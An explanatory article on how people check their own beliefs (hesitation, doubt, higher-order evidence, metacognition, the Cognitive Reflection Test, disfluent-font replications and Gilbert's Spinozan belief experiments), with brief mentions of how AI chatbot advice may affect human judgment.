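# How people check their own beliefs, and how those checks weaken under time pressure, mental load and reliance on AI

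## What checks do people have on their own beliefs?

People take most of their beliefs from others or from first impressions, and some of those beliefs are false. They can catch errors before acting on them by slowing down, questioning a claim, questioning their own judgment, or considering how they would defend the claim to someone else. Psychologists study these checks mainly through experiments, often by limiting the time or attention people have for checking, while philosophers ask when a person ought to heed them. Interest has grown since large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, came into everyday use. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) note in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that a chatbot gives a single finished answer, whereas a search engine returns documents for the reader to judge.

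Suppose a man gets a message from his cousin saying that the city will shut off the tap water at midnight. The message is false, and he is about to forward it to his family. Several checks could still stop him. He might wait a few seconds and remember a similar rumour from last winter. He might find it odd that a city would announce this through his cousin. He might think that he is tired and may be misreading the message. Or he might imagine his sister asking where he got it.

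The wait is *hesitation*, a delay before committing to an answer, which gives a competing answer or an objection time to surface. But if the man spends it looking for his keys, he may think of neither and just forward the message a little later. *Doubt* is a feeling or judgment that a belief one holds or is about to adopt may be false. It can be as faint as unease or as definite as the thought about the cousin, and it need not end in disbelief, since the man may decide that he cannot tell. *Suspension of judgment* is declining to answer or to form a belief because one does not know enough. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, treat it as a decision separate from the choice of an answer.

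*Second-order reasoning* is reasoning about the quality of one's own reasoning, such as asking how likely one is to be wrong. In *Higher-Order Evidence*, the philosopher David Christensen (2010) imagines a medical resident who diagnoses a patient, prescribes treatment, and then learns from a nurse that the resident hasn't slept for 36 hours. The resident should be less confident in the diagnosis until rechecking it carefully, even though the patient's symptoms haven't changed. Christensen distinguishes two ways of being fallible. A person's evidence may be so thin that even faultless reasoning from it leads to error, or the person may reason badly from good evidence. The lack of sleep is relevant only to the risk of reasoning badly, and it gives a rested colleague who hears about it no new reason to distrust her own reading of the case.

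Feeling clear-headed is a poor guide to whether you are reasoning well, so you sometimes have to judge from your circumstances instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the example of a pilot who draws a conclusion from her dials and maps, then notices that she is high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving people feeling clear-headed. In the example, pilots doing such calculations at that height get them right only half the time. She has to infer that she may be wrong from her altitude, because her thinking would feel clear either way. But a reason for self-doubt isn't always strong enough to justify giup a belief. The same encyclopedia's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives the example of a known practical joker who announces with a smirk that you have swallowed a hallucinogen, in which case you may go on believing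 what you believed before. The case is harder for an eyewitness who saw a murderer at close range and then reads that eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident, and philosophers have no agreed rule for it.

The sister adds *accountability*, the expectation that one may have to justify a judgment to others and face consequences for it. The man only has to expect her to question him, even if she never does, and the consequence may be no worse than looking foolish. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe people adjusting the confidence they express, and deciding whether to judge at all, partly with their reputations in mind.

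These checks depend on one another. Doubt usually takes some time to form, so people who never hesitate have few chances to doubt, but a doubt that comes quickly gives them a reason to hesitate. Second-order reasoning, in which people doubt a belief because of facts about themselves, also takes time and attention, which are scarce for the tired and hurried people who need it most. Accountability provides no evidence about the belief itself, but it motivates people to put effort into the other checks. That motive may do little good if they lack the time or knowledge to use those checks. An experiment that removes one check therefore tends to affect the others.

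### Noticing a problem and acting on it

All these checks involve both *monitoring*, which means estimating how well one's thinking is going, and *control*, which means acting on that estimate by continuing, stopping, revising an answer or withholding it. The distinction comes from *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), which divides thinking into an object level, where remembering and calculating happen, and a meta-level, which holds a running model of the object level. Information flows up to the meta-level in monitoring and back down in control.

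Their work and *Metacognitive aspects of memory* (2007) both illustrate this loop with a student preparing for an exam, who goes through it many times in an evening. She decides how well she needs to know a fact, studies it, judges how well she knows it now, and compares the two. If her judgment falls short of the standard, she carries on or tries another method, and once it reaches the standard, she stops. If she overestimates how well she knows the fact, she stops too early, because her control of her studying works correctly but relies on a wrong judgment.

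Monitoring can also work without control, as Nelson and Narens point out. The man with the message, for example, may doubt it and forward it anyway, just in case. A wrong final answer is therefore weak evidence that a person noticed nothing. Researchers need some measure of monitoring besides the answer, and they often ask people how confident they are. Nelson and Narens advised studying the distortions in such reports with as much interest as what the reports reveal.

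The estimate can come from different sources. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes feelings that arise from the task, such as ease, confusion or a sense of error, from explicit judgments that people base on beliefs about their own abilities. The *feeling of rightness*, the immediate sense that a first answer is correct, is one of these feelings. People can report their explicit judgments, so they can also use them when someone asks for a justification.

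### The bat and the ball

Much of the research on checking starts from a contrast between intuitive and deliberate thinking. Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, describe intuition as fast, automatic and low in effort, and reflection, or deliberation, as slow, controlled and effortful. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, gives recognizing your maths teacher's face as an example of intuitive thinking and working out the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places as an example of deliberate thinking. The paper also introduced the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three short problems chosen because, unlike the square root, they bring a wrong answer to mind.

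In the best known of them, someone buys a bat and a ball for $1.10 in total. The bat is $1.00 dearer than the ball, and people have to work out the ball's price. It is 5 cents, but most readers think of 10 cents at once. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10 and *x* = 0.05.

The other two problems work in the same way. If 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, 100 machines also take 5 minutes to make 100 widgets, but the tempting answer is 100 minutes. If a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, it covered half the lake on day 47, but the tempting answer is day 24. Frederick contrasts the bat and ball with a banana and a bagel that cost 37 cents together, where the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The algebra is the same (the bagel costs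 12 cents), but with these numbers people have no ready-made answer to resist.

Frederick says the test measures the ability or disposition to "resist reporting the first response that comes to mind." But it also depends on arithmetic, so a person may sense that 10 cents is wrong and still fail to find the right figure. Mata, Ferreira and Sherman suggest in *The Metacognitive Advantage of Deliberative Thinkers* (2013) that someone who works through to 5 cents has usually thought of both answers and can compare them, whereas someone who stops at 10 cents may have thought of only that one, and so has little reason to doubt it.

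These problems are designed to make the first answer wrong. Most everyday questions are not, so the problems don't show that intuition generally yields errors and deliberation yields truth. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* criticizes the habit of assigning each mode its own kind of answer, as if the other mode could never produce it. Deliberation also does more than correct errors. *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning* lists four functions: controlling a response, generating one, justifying one, and regulation. A person can therefore deliberate at length to justify a wrong answer, such as 10 cents.

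### Taking away time and attention

Experimenters study what deliberation contributes by trying to prevent it. One method is *time pressure*, a deadline shorter than the time people would otherwise take. According to Isler and Yilmaz, recent experiments typically give people 5 or 10 seconds to answer and compare them with others who must wait at least 10 or 20 seconds. This comparison cannot show whether hurrying made answers worse or waiting improved them unless the experiment also includes a group with no time restrictions.

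The right length for a deadline depends on the task. De Neys and Raoelison (2025), in *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition on complex reasoning tasks*, asked people to rate the reasoning of characters in short descriptions. With no deadline and a single rating scale, a rating took about 12 seconds on average, and the fastest quarter of responses took less than 6.3 seconds, so they set the limit at 6 seconds. The screen turned yellow 1.5 seconds before the deadline. *Adieu Bias*, a training study with French speakers, used a 3-second limit because pretesting showed that people needed about that long to read the opening text, move the mouse and click. Isler and Yilmaz found that many people in their deadline conditions overran the limit when the software did not enforce it.

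The other method is *cognitive load*, a demand on working memory, the small store that holds what a person is thinking about at the moment. Participants usually memorize a pattern of dots in a grid, answer the question, and then pick the pattern out of four options. A good comparison group does the same with an easier pattern, so any difference between the groups should come from the strain on memory. In *The Dual Process model*, an experiment on how people judge intentions, the high-load pattern was five scattered dots in a 4 × 4 grid and the low-load pattern was four dots in a line. Online, participants can cheat by photographing the screen. To prevent this, Isler and Yilmaz made them hold down two keys at opposite ends of the keyboard to see the dots, which left no hand free for a phone.

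The *two-response procedure* combines both methods and lets each person serve as their own comparison. In De Neys and Raoelison's version a participant

1. sees a grid pattern for two seconds and tries to remember it;
2. reads the item and answers before the deadline, with the pattern still in mind;
3. picks the pattern from four alternatives;
4. sees the item again and answers with no deadline and nothing to remember.

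Participants in *Reasoning about climate change* read instructions to give "the very first answer that comes to mind" as their fast answer. Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, used the same procedure, in which people answer quickly and then answer again, to test the assumption that people start with an intuitive answer and correct it only later, if at all. A wrong answer followed by a right one fits that assumption, but two right answers don't, because the person was right before having much chance to deliberate.

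That reading holds only if the first stage prevents deliberation, and De Neys and Raoelison acknowledge that nobody knows how short a deadline or how heavy a load would guarantee this. When they ran a stricter version, with a 5.5-second deadline and a harder pattern to memorize, the number of participants excluded for missed deadlines or failed memory checks rose from 5 to 43, out of 240 each time. Stricter limits prevent more deliberation, but they also leave a more select group of participants.

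### More gullible or less discerning

In many of these experiments, people end by marking statements as true or false. Suppose a group of readers sees equal numbers of true and false headlines and accepts 80% of the true ones and 30% of the false. Signal detection theory is a way to score such choices on two measures. *Discrimination*, measured as d-prime, is the ability to tell true from false. *Response bias*, measured here by the criterion *c*, is a general lean towards answering "true" or "false", separate from that ability.

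Imagine that every headline strikes a reader as more or less plausible. True headlines seem more plausible on average, but the two sets overlap. D-prime is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. The reader accepts whatever lies above some cut-off, and *c* gives the position of that cut-off relative to the midpoint between the averages. Zero means no lean, and a negative value means a lean towards "true". If both sets follow normal curves of equal width, the calculation needs only *z*, the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve:

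d-prime = *z*(0.80) − *z*(0.30) = 0.842 + 0.524 ≈ 1.37

*c* = −½ × [*z*(0.80) + *z*(0.30)] = −½ × (0.842 − 0.524) ≈ −0.16

Now let the readers change in one of two ways.

| Readers | True headlines accepted | False headlines accepted | d-prime | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Less discerning | 75% | 35% | 1.06 | −0.14 |
| More gullible | 88% | 42% | 1.38 | −0.49 |

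The less discerning readers still accept 55% of all headlines, but they are worse at telling true from false. The more gullible readers accept 65% because they are readier to believe any headline, though they separate true from false as well as before. Both groups now believe more falsehoods, so a researcher who showed them only false headlines could not tell the two changes apart. Subtracting the percentage of false headlines accepted from the percentage of true ones can also mislead. Among the more gullible readers, this gap shrinks from 50 points to 46, even though their discernment has not changed under this model.

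Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, call the two quantities truth sensitivity and overall threshold, and add a third factor, myside bias, the tendency to accept what agrees with one's own views. The difference between the first two matters when choosing a remedy. A general warning that made people warier of every headline could return the more gullible readers to where they began, but they would also start rejecting some true headlines. The less discerning readers would believe fewer falsehoods too, but they would be no better at telling which headlines were false.

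## What makes someone stop and reconsider an answer?

Someone who answers 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem could find the mistake with a few seconds of arithmetic, but whether she checks depends partly on how right the answer feels. The psychologist Valerie Thompson proposed in 2009 that a first answer comes to mind with a feeling of rightness, which influences what the person does next. *Meta-Reasoning* (Ackerman and Thompson, 2017) reviews the evidence. The more easily an answer comes to mind, the more right it tends to feel, so the person spends less time reconsidering it and is less likely to change it. Psychologists call this ease *answer fluency* and usually measure it by how quickly people respond.

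Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook (2011), in *Intuition, Reason, and Metacognition*, tested the idea on four tasks, each with a different group of people. Sixty people judged conditional inferences (arguments built on "if p, then q"), 48 judged a three-term variant of these, 128 solved base-rate problems and 64 judged syllogisms. Everyone gave a quick first answer, rated how right it felt, and then took as long as they liked to answer again. On all four tasks, people spent longer rethinking their first answer, and changed it more often, when it had felt less right. Faster first answers also tended to feel more right than slower ones.

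*Metareasoning* (Ball and Richardson, 2025) retells a classic base-rate problem in which psychologists interview 5 engineers and 995 lawyers and then pick one description at random. The description is of Dan, who enjoys carpentry and mathematical puzzles. It suggests an engineer, but the numbers strongly favour a lawyer. In other base-rate problems, the description and the numbers favour the same answer. *Fluency and Feeling of Rightness* (Wang and Thompson, 2019) reports that people in the 2011 experiment answered more slowly and felt less sure of their first answers when the description and the numbers conflicted. They then spent longer rethinking those answers and changed more of them.

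Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023), in *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, found the same pattern with syllogisms. In the first of their two experiments, 40 students judged 48 syllogisms twice each and rated how right their first answers felt on a seven-point scale. The ratings averaged 3.86 for answers they later changed and 5.35 for answers they kept. Students spent about 20 seconds rethinking answers they changed and 11 seconds rethinking those they kept. Ratings were much more closely related to rethinking time (average within-person correlation −0.44) than to the time taken to begin the first answer (−0.17).

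A weak feeling of rightness led the students to reconsider their answers but didn't show them which answer was right, and the rethinking did little good. In the first experiment, the share of correct answers rose from 59.7% to 61.9%, where guessing would give 50%. The students changed about 17% of their answers. Because they could only answer yes or no, each change either corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one. The figures imply that out of every 100 answers, they corrected nine or ten and spoiled about seven.

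The feeling can also mislead people about which answers need another look. Ackerman and Thompson mention that people expect an anagram they can pronounce, such as HIWEN, to be easier than HNWEI, although it is harder to solve. Familiar subject matter can likewise raise people's confidence in their reasoning while making the reasoning worse. In experiments that Ball and Richardson describe, people were about as confident in their wrong answers to problems like the bat and ball as in their right answers to general-knowledge questions. They were more confident still when they got the tricky problems right, so their confidence did carry some information. (Whether people can still sense their errors under mental load is a separate question.)

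### Does ease cause the feeling?

A hard problem can itself produce a slow answer, a weak feeling of rightness and a long second look, so the correlations don't prove that ease produces the feeling or that the feeling produces the rethinking. A better test changes the ease while keeping the problem the same. In one such experiment, which Ackerman and Thompson describe, people saw a problem followed by a proposed solution and judged whether the solution was correct. They accepted more solutions that appeared 50 milliseconds after the problem than solutions that appeared after 150 or 300 milliseconds, whether or not the solutions were correct.

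Response time is an awkward measure of how easily an answer comes to mind, because it also includes the time taken to deliver the answer. People might notice how long the whole response takes and doubt their answer when it is slow. Stewart and colleagues tested this by slowing the computer mouse on half of the trials, which added about three seconds to the first response but none to the thinking before it. The slow mouse had no reliable effect on feeling of rightness, rethinking time or answer changes. The average feeling of rightness was 5.12 with the normal mouse and 5.10 with the slow one. In a second experiment with 40 other students, who could not predict which trials would be slow, the averages were 4.57 and 4.48.

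These results fit the view that the feeling depends on how easily the answer comes to mind. But they mainly count against a rival explanation, since the slow mouse did not make the answers harder to find. The samples were large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but perhaps not a small one. The students also knew the mouse was slow, as Stewart and colleagues acknowledge, and may have ignored the delay when they rated their answers.

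Wang and Thompson tested whether the feeling of rightness affects people's decision to reconsider an answer. They tried to change the feeling without changing answer fluency, the ease with which an answer comes to mind. In two experiments with 64 participants each, people judged 32 syllogisms, and after each answer they saw a question containing an arbitrary number that was either high (80% or 90%) or low (10% or 20%). They then rated their feeling of rightness from 0 to 100 and said whether they would like to try the problem again. The high numbers raised the ratings but had no effect on which problems people wanted to retry. Answer fluency predicted both the ratings and the choices.

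The result may mean that the ease of an answer determines whether people reconsider it, and that the feeling of rightness only accompanies that ease. But the arbitrary numbers may have changed how people used the rating scale without changing what they felt. Memory research also provides evidence against the first reading. Wang and Thompson describe an experiment in which similar numbers raised people's ratings of how well they would remember word pairs, and people then chose fewer of those pairs to study again. So it remains unclear whether the feeling itself influences the decision to reconsider.

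Changes of mind are more common after slow answers in some tasks and after fast answers in others. *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, a study of perceptual decisions, reports more changes after slow first responses, but cites earlier studies with other tasks that linked changes to fast ones.

### Hard-to-read fonts

If a sense of difficulty makes people reflect, printing a problem in a hard-to-read font might make them reflect too. Adam Alter and colleagues reported in 2007 that it does. They gave the Cognitive Reflection Test to 40 Princeton students, half of them in a normal font and half in one that was hard to read. Students with the normal font solved 1.90 of the three problems on average, and those with the hard-to-read font solved 2.45. Alter and colleagues suggested that people mistake the difficulty of reading for difficulty in the problem, and so think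 harder. Several bestsellers mention the finding, including Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

Valerie Thompson and researchers in two other laboratories tried to build on the result but had trouble reproducing it. *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues* (Thompson, Prowse Turner and colleagues, 2013) reports five experiments in which hard-to-read text had no effect on feeling of rightness, later confidence or accuracy. People spent longer on it but did not change more answers. In two further experiments, the hard font improved scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test only among people of high cognitive ability. This seemed to reconcile the findings, because Alter's group had studied students at elite universities.

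Alter and two of the original team replied that the new problems had been too hard for most participants, who could not have solved them however long they thought. Thompson, Ackerman and colleagues (2013) answered in *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency in the monitoring* that one sample had solved about two-thirds of the test, much like the Princeton students, and still showed no overall benefit from the hard font. They also argued that ease of reading differs from ease of answering. The hard font hadn't slowed people's first answers, and they took longer only when they thought again. Thompson and colleagues speculated that most of them may have used that extra time to justify the answer they already had.

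*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) then pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it, for a total of 7,367 people. People solved 1.43 problems on average with the normal font and 1.42 with the hard-to-read font. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.06 fewer problems solved with the hard-to-read font to 0.05 more. Only the original experiment had found a significant benefit from the hard-to-read font.

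That benefit came entirely from the problem about machines and widgets, which 16 of 20 students solved in the hard font and only 4 of 20 in the normal one. In another sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it. If the students with the normal font had done that well, the original difference would not have been significant (*p* = 0.36). The students with the hard font did slightly worse on the bat and ball problem, the one people most often cite in connection with this finding.

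Meyer and colleagues tested whether hard fonts help only able people. They found no benefit among Yale students or people with high scores on either an intelligence test or a standard college-entrance test in mathematics. They also told 5,325 people that the tempting answers were wrong and let them try again, to identify those who could solve all three problems. The 2,145 who could had averaged 2.46 correct answers before the hint with the normal font and 2.45 with the hard one. People took slightly longer with the hard font, about 53 seconds instead of 50, but that may just be reading time.

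The failure is only weak evidence against the theory about answer fluency, because a hard-to-read font doesn't seem to change how easily an answer comes to mind. It is stronger evidence against the idea that adding incidental difficulty makes people reflect. There is better evidence that hard-to-read fonts help people remember what they read, probably because slower reading helps memory but not arithmetic.

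### How sure is sure enough?

The feeling of rightness concerns only the first answer, but some problems take hours or days to solve. Ackerman and Thompson's *meta-reasoning framework* extends Nelson and Narens's loop of monitoring and control to the whole process of solving a problem. In their example, an engineer about to design a bridge first makes an *initial judgment of solvability*, an estimate of whether the problem has a solution that she can find. She goes ahead because she has built similar bridges. If she had been less optimistic, she might have given up or asked for help.

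Her first design gives her only a moderate feeling of rightness, so she looks for a better one. As she works, she has an *intermediate confidence* in each candidate design. Her second design seems good, but something bothers her, and she eventually realizes that it would exceed the budget. This gives her a strong *feeling of error*, and she calls a colleague to ask about other materials. She finishes when her *final confidence* is high enough. If she had given up, she would have made a *final judgment of solvability*, an estimate of whether the problem can be solved. That would help her decide whether to consult someone else or tell the client that the requirements are impossible.

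Researchers have studied some of these judgments much more than others. In experiments on the feeling of error, for example, people felt it more strongly after wrong answers than after right ones, but they had no chance to change their answers, so the experiments couldn't show whether the feeling leads to corrections.

The framework also helps explain why people who can solve the bat-and-ball problem still answer 10 cents. The answer may feel so right that they see no reason to check it. It may feel a little doubtful but good enough for their purposes. Or they may not care enough about being right to check. An experimenter who sees only the wrong answer can't tell these cases apart, and a remedy for one may be useless for the others. For example, a warning about trick questions might help people who feel certain but would do little for people who don't care.

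People also tend to settle for less certainty the longer they work on a problem. Ackerman (2014) asked people to rate their confidence every few seconds while they solved problems. Confidence in the current answer tends to rise with time, but the confidence people require before they stop falls, a pattern Ackerman calls the Diminishing Criterion Model. Suppose someone wants to be 90% sure at first but will settle for 50% after a minute. If an easy problem makes her 95% sure within ten seconds, she answers. If a harder one leaves her only 55% sure after a minute, she still answers, although she would have rejected that answer at the start.

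Ackerman and Thompson report that people's final confidence in an answer can be as low as 20%, even when they are free to respond "I don't know". If their standard were fixed, they would either reach it or give up. A long delay before an answer therefore doesn't guarantee quality, since people may lower their standard as they think. People can also err in the other direction. They often gather more information than they need, even when they have to pay for it and it is objectively useless, perhaps because having more information makes them feel surer.

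Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, explain when people will withhold an answer altogether. In their model, a person retrieves the best answer she can, estimates the probability that it is correct, and gives it only if that probability passes a criterion. The criterion depends on what is at stake. Imagine a quiz that awards *g* points for a right answer, deducts *l* points for a wrong one and gives nothing for silence. Someone who thinks her answer has probability *p* of being right gains on average by giving it when

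*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *l*, that is, when *p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*).

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one point, a person should answer whenever she is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer loses four points, she should be more than 80% sure. Koriat and Goldsmith found that people become more selective when the penalty for errors is larger. The answers they give are then more accurate, but they also withhold some correct ones.

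Withholding only works if people can tell which of their answers are doubtful. When Koriat and Goldsmith used deceptive questions, which bring a wrong answer to mind with high confidence, the freedom to stay silent did much less for accuracy. A high criterion offers little protection against a wrong answer that feels certain, such as 10 cents. The model also makes Ackerman's 20% answers look less strange. If a wrong answer costs nothing, *l* is zero and any guess is worth making, so people may say "I don't know" less often simply because mistakes are cheap. (Marcoccia and colleagues study what happens to this choice when AI advice is available.)

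### Two intuitions in competition

Wim De Neys has a different explanation of what starts deliberation. He argues in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* that leading accounts of the switch between intuition and deliberation fail because they don't explain why anyone would start to deliberate. Suppose you can win a prize by drawing a red marble from one of two trays. The small tray has one red marble among 10, and the large tray has nine among 100. The small tray gives the better chance, 10% against 9%, but people often choose the large one because it has more red marbles. Traditional theories hold that only deliberation takes the proportions into account. If so, someone who hasn't yet deliberated has only one answer in mind, and nothing conflicts with it to make her reconsider.

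In De Neys's own account, intuition can supply both answers. A person used to fractions may quickly sense that the small tray is better while also feeling drawn to the nine red marbles. If one intuition is much stronger, she follows it. If they are about equally strong, she is uncertain, and she starts to deliberate once her uncertainty passes a threshold. Deliberation can strengthen one answer or weaken the other, and she stops when her uncertainty drops back below the threshold.

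Some invented numbers make the loop easier to follow. Let uncertainty be 1 minus the difference in strength between the two intuitions, and let the threshold for deliberating be 0.75. Someone who feels the pull of the large tray at 0.8 and of the small tray at 0.3 has an uncertainty of 0.5, so she takes the large tray without deliberating. If the strengths are instead 0.8 and 0.7, her uncertainty is 0.9 and she starts deliberating. If she works out the percentages, the small tray may rise to 0.95 and the large one fall to 0.4. Her uncertainty is then 0.45, and she stops. She would also stop if she talked herself into the large tray, because the loop ends when the conflict is resolved, whether or not the answer is right.

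This account overlaps with Thompson's, because problems that bring two conflicting answers to mind also produce weaker feelings of rightness. But it depends on people having correct intuitions, and the evidence on that is mixed. Ball and Richardson cite a 2019 study by Bago and De Neys in which most people who solved a Cognitive Reflection Test problem after thinking about it had already solved it under severe time pressure or mental load. In another study, people thought aloud, and most of those who reached the right answer had started with it.

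A later think-aloud study used verbal puzzles instead of mathematical ones. One asks what you would light first if you walked into a dark room with a single match and found an oil lamp, a newspaper and some wood. The answer is the match. In this study, most correct answers did involve reflection, and most of the tempting wrong ones did not. So people sometimes reach the right answer by intuition and sometimes only after reflection, and the proportion seems to vary with the problem.

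Conflict may also arise without a correct intuition. Ball and Richardson describe experiments with altered versions of Dan's problem, in which the psychologists had deliberately interviewed two lawyers and two engineers, so the 995 lawyers in the wider group no longer mattered. People's response times and confidence still showed signs of conflict. They seem to have applied a rule about proportions without noticing that it no longer fitted. Such uncertainty may prompt people to deliberate, but it doesn't show that their first answer was wrong.

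In *Rule-Based Reasoning Is Fast and Belief-Based Reasoning Can Be Slow*, Newman, Gibb and Thompson (2017) had people solve base-rate and conditional problems under a tight deadline and then again without one. The fast answers already reflected the rules of probability and logic, which supports De Neys's claim that intuition can handle them. But the slow answers also reflected people's background beliefs, which older theories had treated as the fast influence. A competing consideration can therefore arise after a person has begun to rethink, and more time may introduce a new source of error.

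Some critics doubt that people switch between two ways of thinking. In models that psychologists developed for simple perceptual choices, a person accumulates evidence for each option until the total for one of them reaches a decision boundary. A more distant boundary makes the person slower but usually more accurate. If reasoning works the same way, people would hesitate because their boundary is distant, without any separate process starting once doubt passes a threshold. De Neys thinks the argument about switching does not depend on whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree, since any theory has to explain why people sometimes think for longer.

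In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) tested whether a single process can explain both kinds of decision. In each of 60 tasks, 128 people chose between two stocks using predictions from four experts, whose past success rates they could see. The researchers told 67 people to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and the other 61 to take their time and reflect. They then compared several models of how people might combine the predictions. Three were step-by-step rules, such as following the most reliable expert who favours one stock over the other. Another was a network in which the experts' predictions and the two stocks strengthen or weaken one another until the network settles on one choice.

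The instructions to reflect made people much slower and improved their choices. But they didn't make people more likely to use step-by-step rules, and the network model best explained most people's decisions in both groups. In this model, people deliberate mainly by checking and adjusting the information that goes into the network, while the process that combines it stays the same. Forst and Glöckner count De Neys among those who explain both modes by adjustments to a single process, so their result counts less against his view than against theories in which people switch to explicit rules when they reflect. The task was also undemanding, because all the information was in view, there was no tempting wrong answer like 10 cents, and nobody had to notice a mistake to do well.

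## Do people believe a claim before they can doubt it?

People come up with an answer like 10 cents themselves, but many other false beliefs come from what they read or hear. The man with the message about the tap water had to understand the sentence before he could find it odd. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that anyone who understands a sentence also believes it, at least for a moment, and has to do extra work to stop believing it. If he is right, people who are too busy to do that work will believe things they would otherwise reject.

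Gilbert contrasted two models of belief, which he named after the 17th-century philosophers René Descartes and Baruch Spinoza. On the *Cartesian model*, a person first understands a claim without taking a view on it, and then accepts or rejects it. On the *Spinozan model*, understanding a claim already means believing it, and rejecting it is a later step that takes effort.

The models make different predictions about people who are interrupted while learning whether a claim is true. Psychologists describe what people learn as a "true" or "false" tag on the claim in memory. In the Cartesian model, people need both tags, while in the Spinozan model they need only the "false" tag because they treat any untagged claim as true.

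Suppose people study 100 true and 100 false claims, and interruptions stop them from tagging 40 of each. On the Spinozan model, they will later remember the 40 untagged false claims as true but make no mistakes about the true ones. On the Cartesian model, they have no tag for 80 claims and must guess. If they guess "true" half the time, they will get 20 claims of each kind wrong. If they guess "true" four times out of five, they will mistake 32 false claims for true ones and 8 true claims for false ones. That looks much like the Spinozan result, and much of the later dispute is about this kind of guessing.

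### Gilbert's experiments

Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, tested the predictions by teaching people words that supposedly came from Hopi, a Native American language. A statement such as "a tica is a fox" stayed on the screen for eight seconds, and then the word "true" or "false" appeared. On some trials a tone sounded just afterwards, and people had to respond to it as quickly as possible. Later, they tried to remember which statements had been true and which false.

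*Believe It or Not* (Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, 2005), a critique of this work, reports the original figures. Without interruptions, people were right about 55% of both the true and the false statements. With interruptions, they were right about 58% of the true statements but only 35% of the false ones. Interruptions reduced accuracy only on the false statements, as the Spinozan model predicts. Gilbert and colleagues found the same pattern when people watched videos of smiles and learned whether each was sincere or fake.

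In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Patrick Malone then tested whether false statements also influence decisions. People played a trial judge and read two crime reports that crawled across a screen. They knew that statements in black were true and statements in red were false. The false statements made one crime seem worse and the other less serious. Half of the readers also had to press a button whenever the digit 5 appeared in a stream of numbers below the false statements.

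Readers without the extra task recommended 6.03 years in prison when the false statements made the crime seem less serious and 7.03 years when they made it seem worse. Distracted readers recommended 5.83 years when the statements made the crime seem less serious and nearly twice that when they made it seem worse. Distracted readers also misremembered more of the false statements as true, but they remembered the true statements no worse than the other readers did. In a third experiment, people read false information about a college student, and time pressure had a similar effect on how much they liked the student.

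The prison sentences are important because readers used the false statements to make a decision, as people do with their beliefs, and nobody asked them to guess at a label. The philosophical paper *Belief* defends the Spinozan model on similar grounds, noting that people draw further conclusions from information they accept under mental load. But the prison sentences don't show when the belief arose. Distracted readers may have believed the red statements as they read them, or forgotten by the end which statements were red.

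### Claims that people have reason to reject

The Hopi statements are unusual because learning that one is false tells you almost nothing. If a tica isn't a fox, it could be anything else. Hasson and colleagues suspected that people can store such a falsehood only as the original statement plus a note that it is false, and that an interruption makes them forget the note. But learning that someone does *not* own a television suggests a certain kind of person, and people can remember that impression instead.

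In their first experiment, 20 Princeton students saw faces, each with a statement about the person and a label marking it true or false. Each face stayed on the screen for four seconds, and on some trials the students were then interrupted by having to classify a tone as high or low. When a statement's falsity was uninformative, as with "this person drinks tea for breakfast", interruptions made students more likely to remember the false statement as true, as in Gilbert's experiments. Interruptions had no such effect when the falsity was informative.

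Their second experiment tested whether people can understand a claim without believing it. Sixteen students read statements such as "this person thinks that things turn out for the best" and then decided as quickly as possible whether a string of letters was a word. People who believe that statement should be quicker to recognize a related word such as "optimist". On the Spinozan model, people believe the statement even before they learn whether it is true, so they should recognize the word just as quickly then. But students recognized related words faster when they had learned that the statement was true than when they didn't yet know. A defender of the Spinozan model could reply that hearing "true" strengthens an existing belief, and 16 students are too few to settle the matter. Still, the result is what one would expect if people can suspend judgment.

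People also know something relevant to most claims they come across, whereas the participants in Gilbert's experiments knew nothing about ticas or the imaginary criminals. In *You don't have to believe everything you read*, Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008) had 36 psychology students study 96 statements about the real world along with their truth values. The students were likely to have firm beliefs about some statements, such as "soft soap is edible", but not others, such as "toothpaste contains sulfur". On half of the trials, they had to press a key when they heard a tone.

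When students had only weak beliefs about a false statement, the tone lowered their later accuracy from 55% to 45%. When a false statement contradicted their firm beliefs, accuracy was 83% without the tone and 79% with it, a difference too small to be statistically reliable in this sample. The tone did not reliably change accuracy on true statements.

Students could have answered a question about soap from general knowledge, even if they had forgotten everything from the study phase. To account for this, Richter and colleagues included questions on statements the students had not studied and varied the deadline for answering. A short deadline reduced accuracy on statements related to firm beliefs much less if the students had studied those statements earlier. This suggests that they had already done some of the checking while studying, though it doesn't rule out a small effect of the tone.

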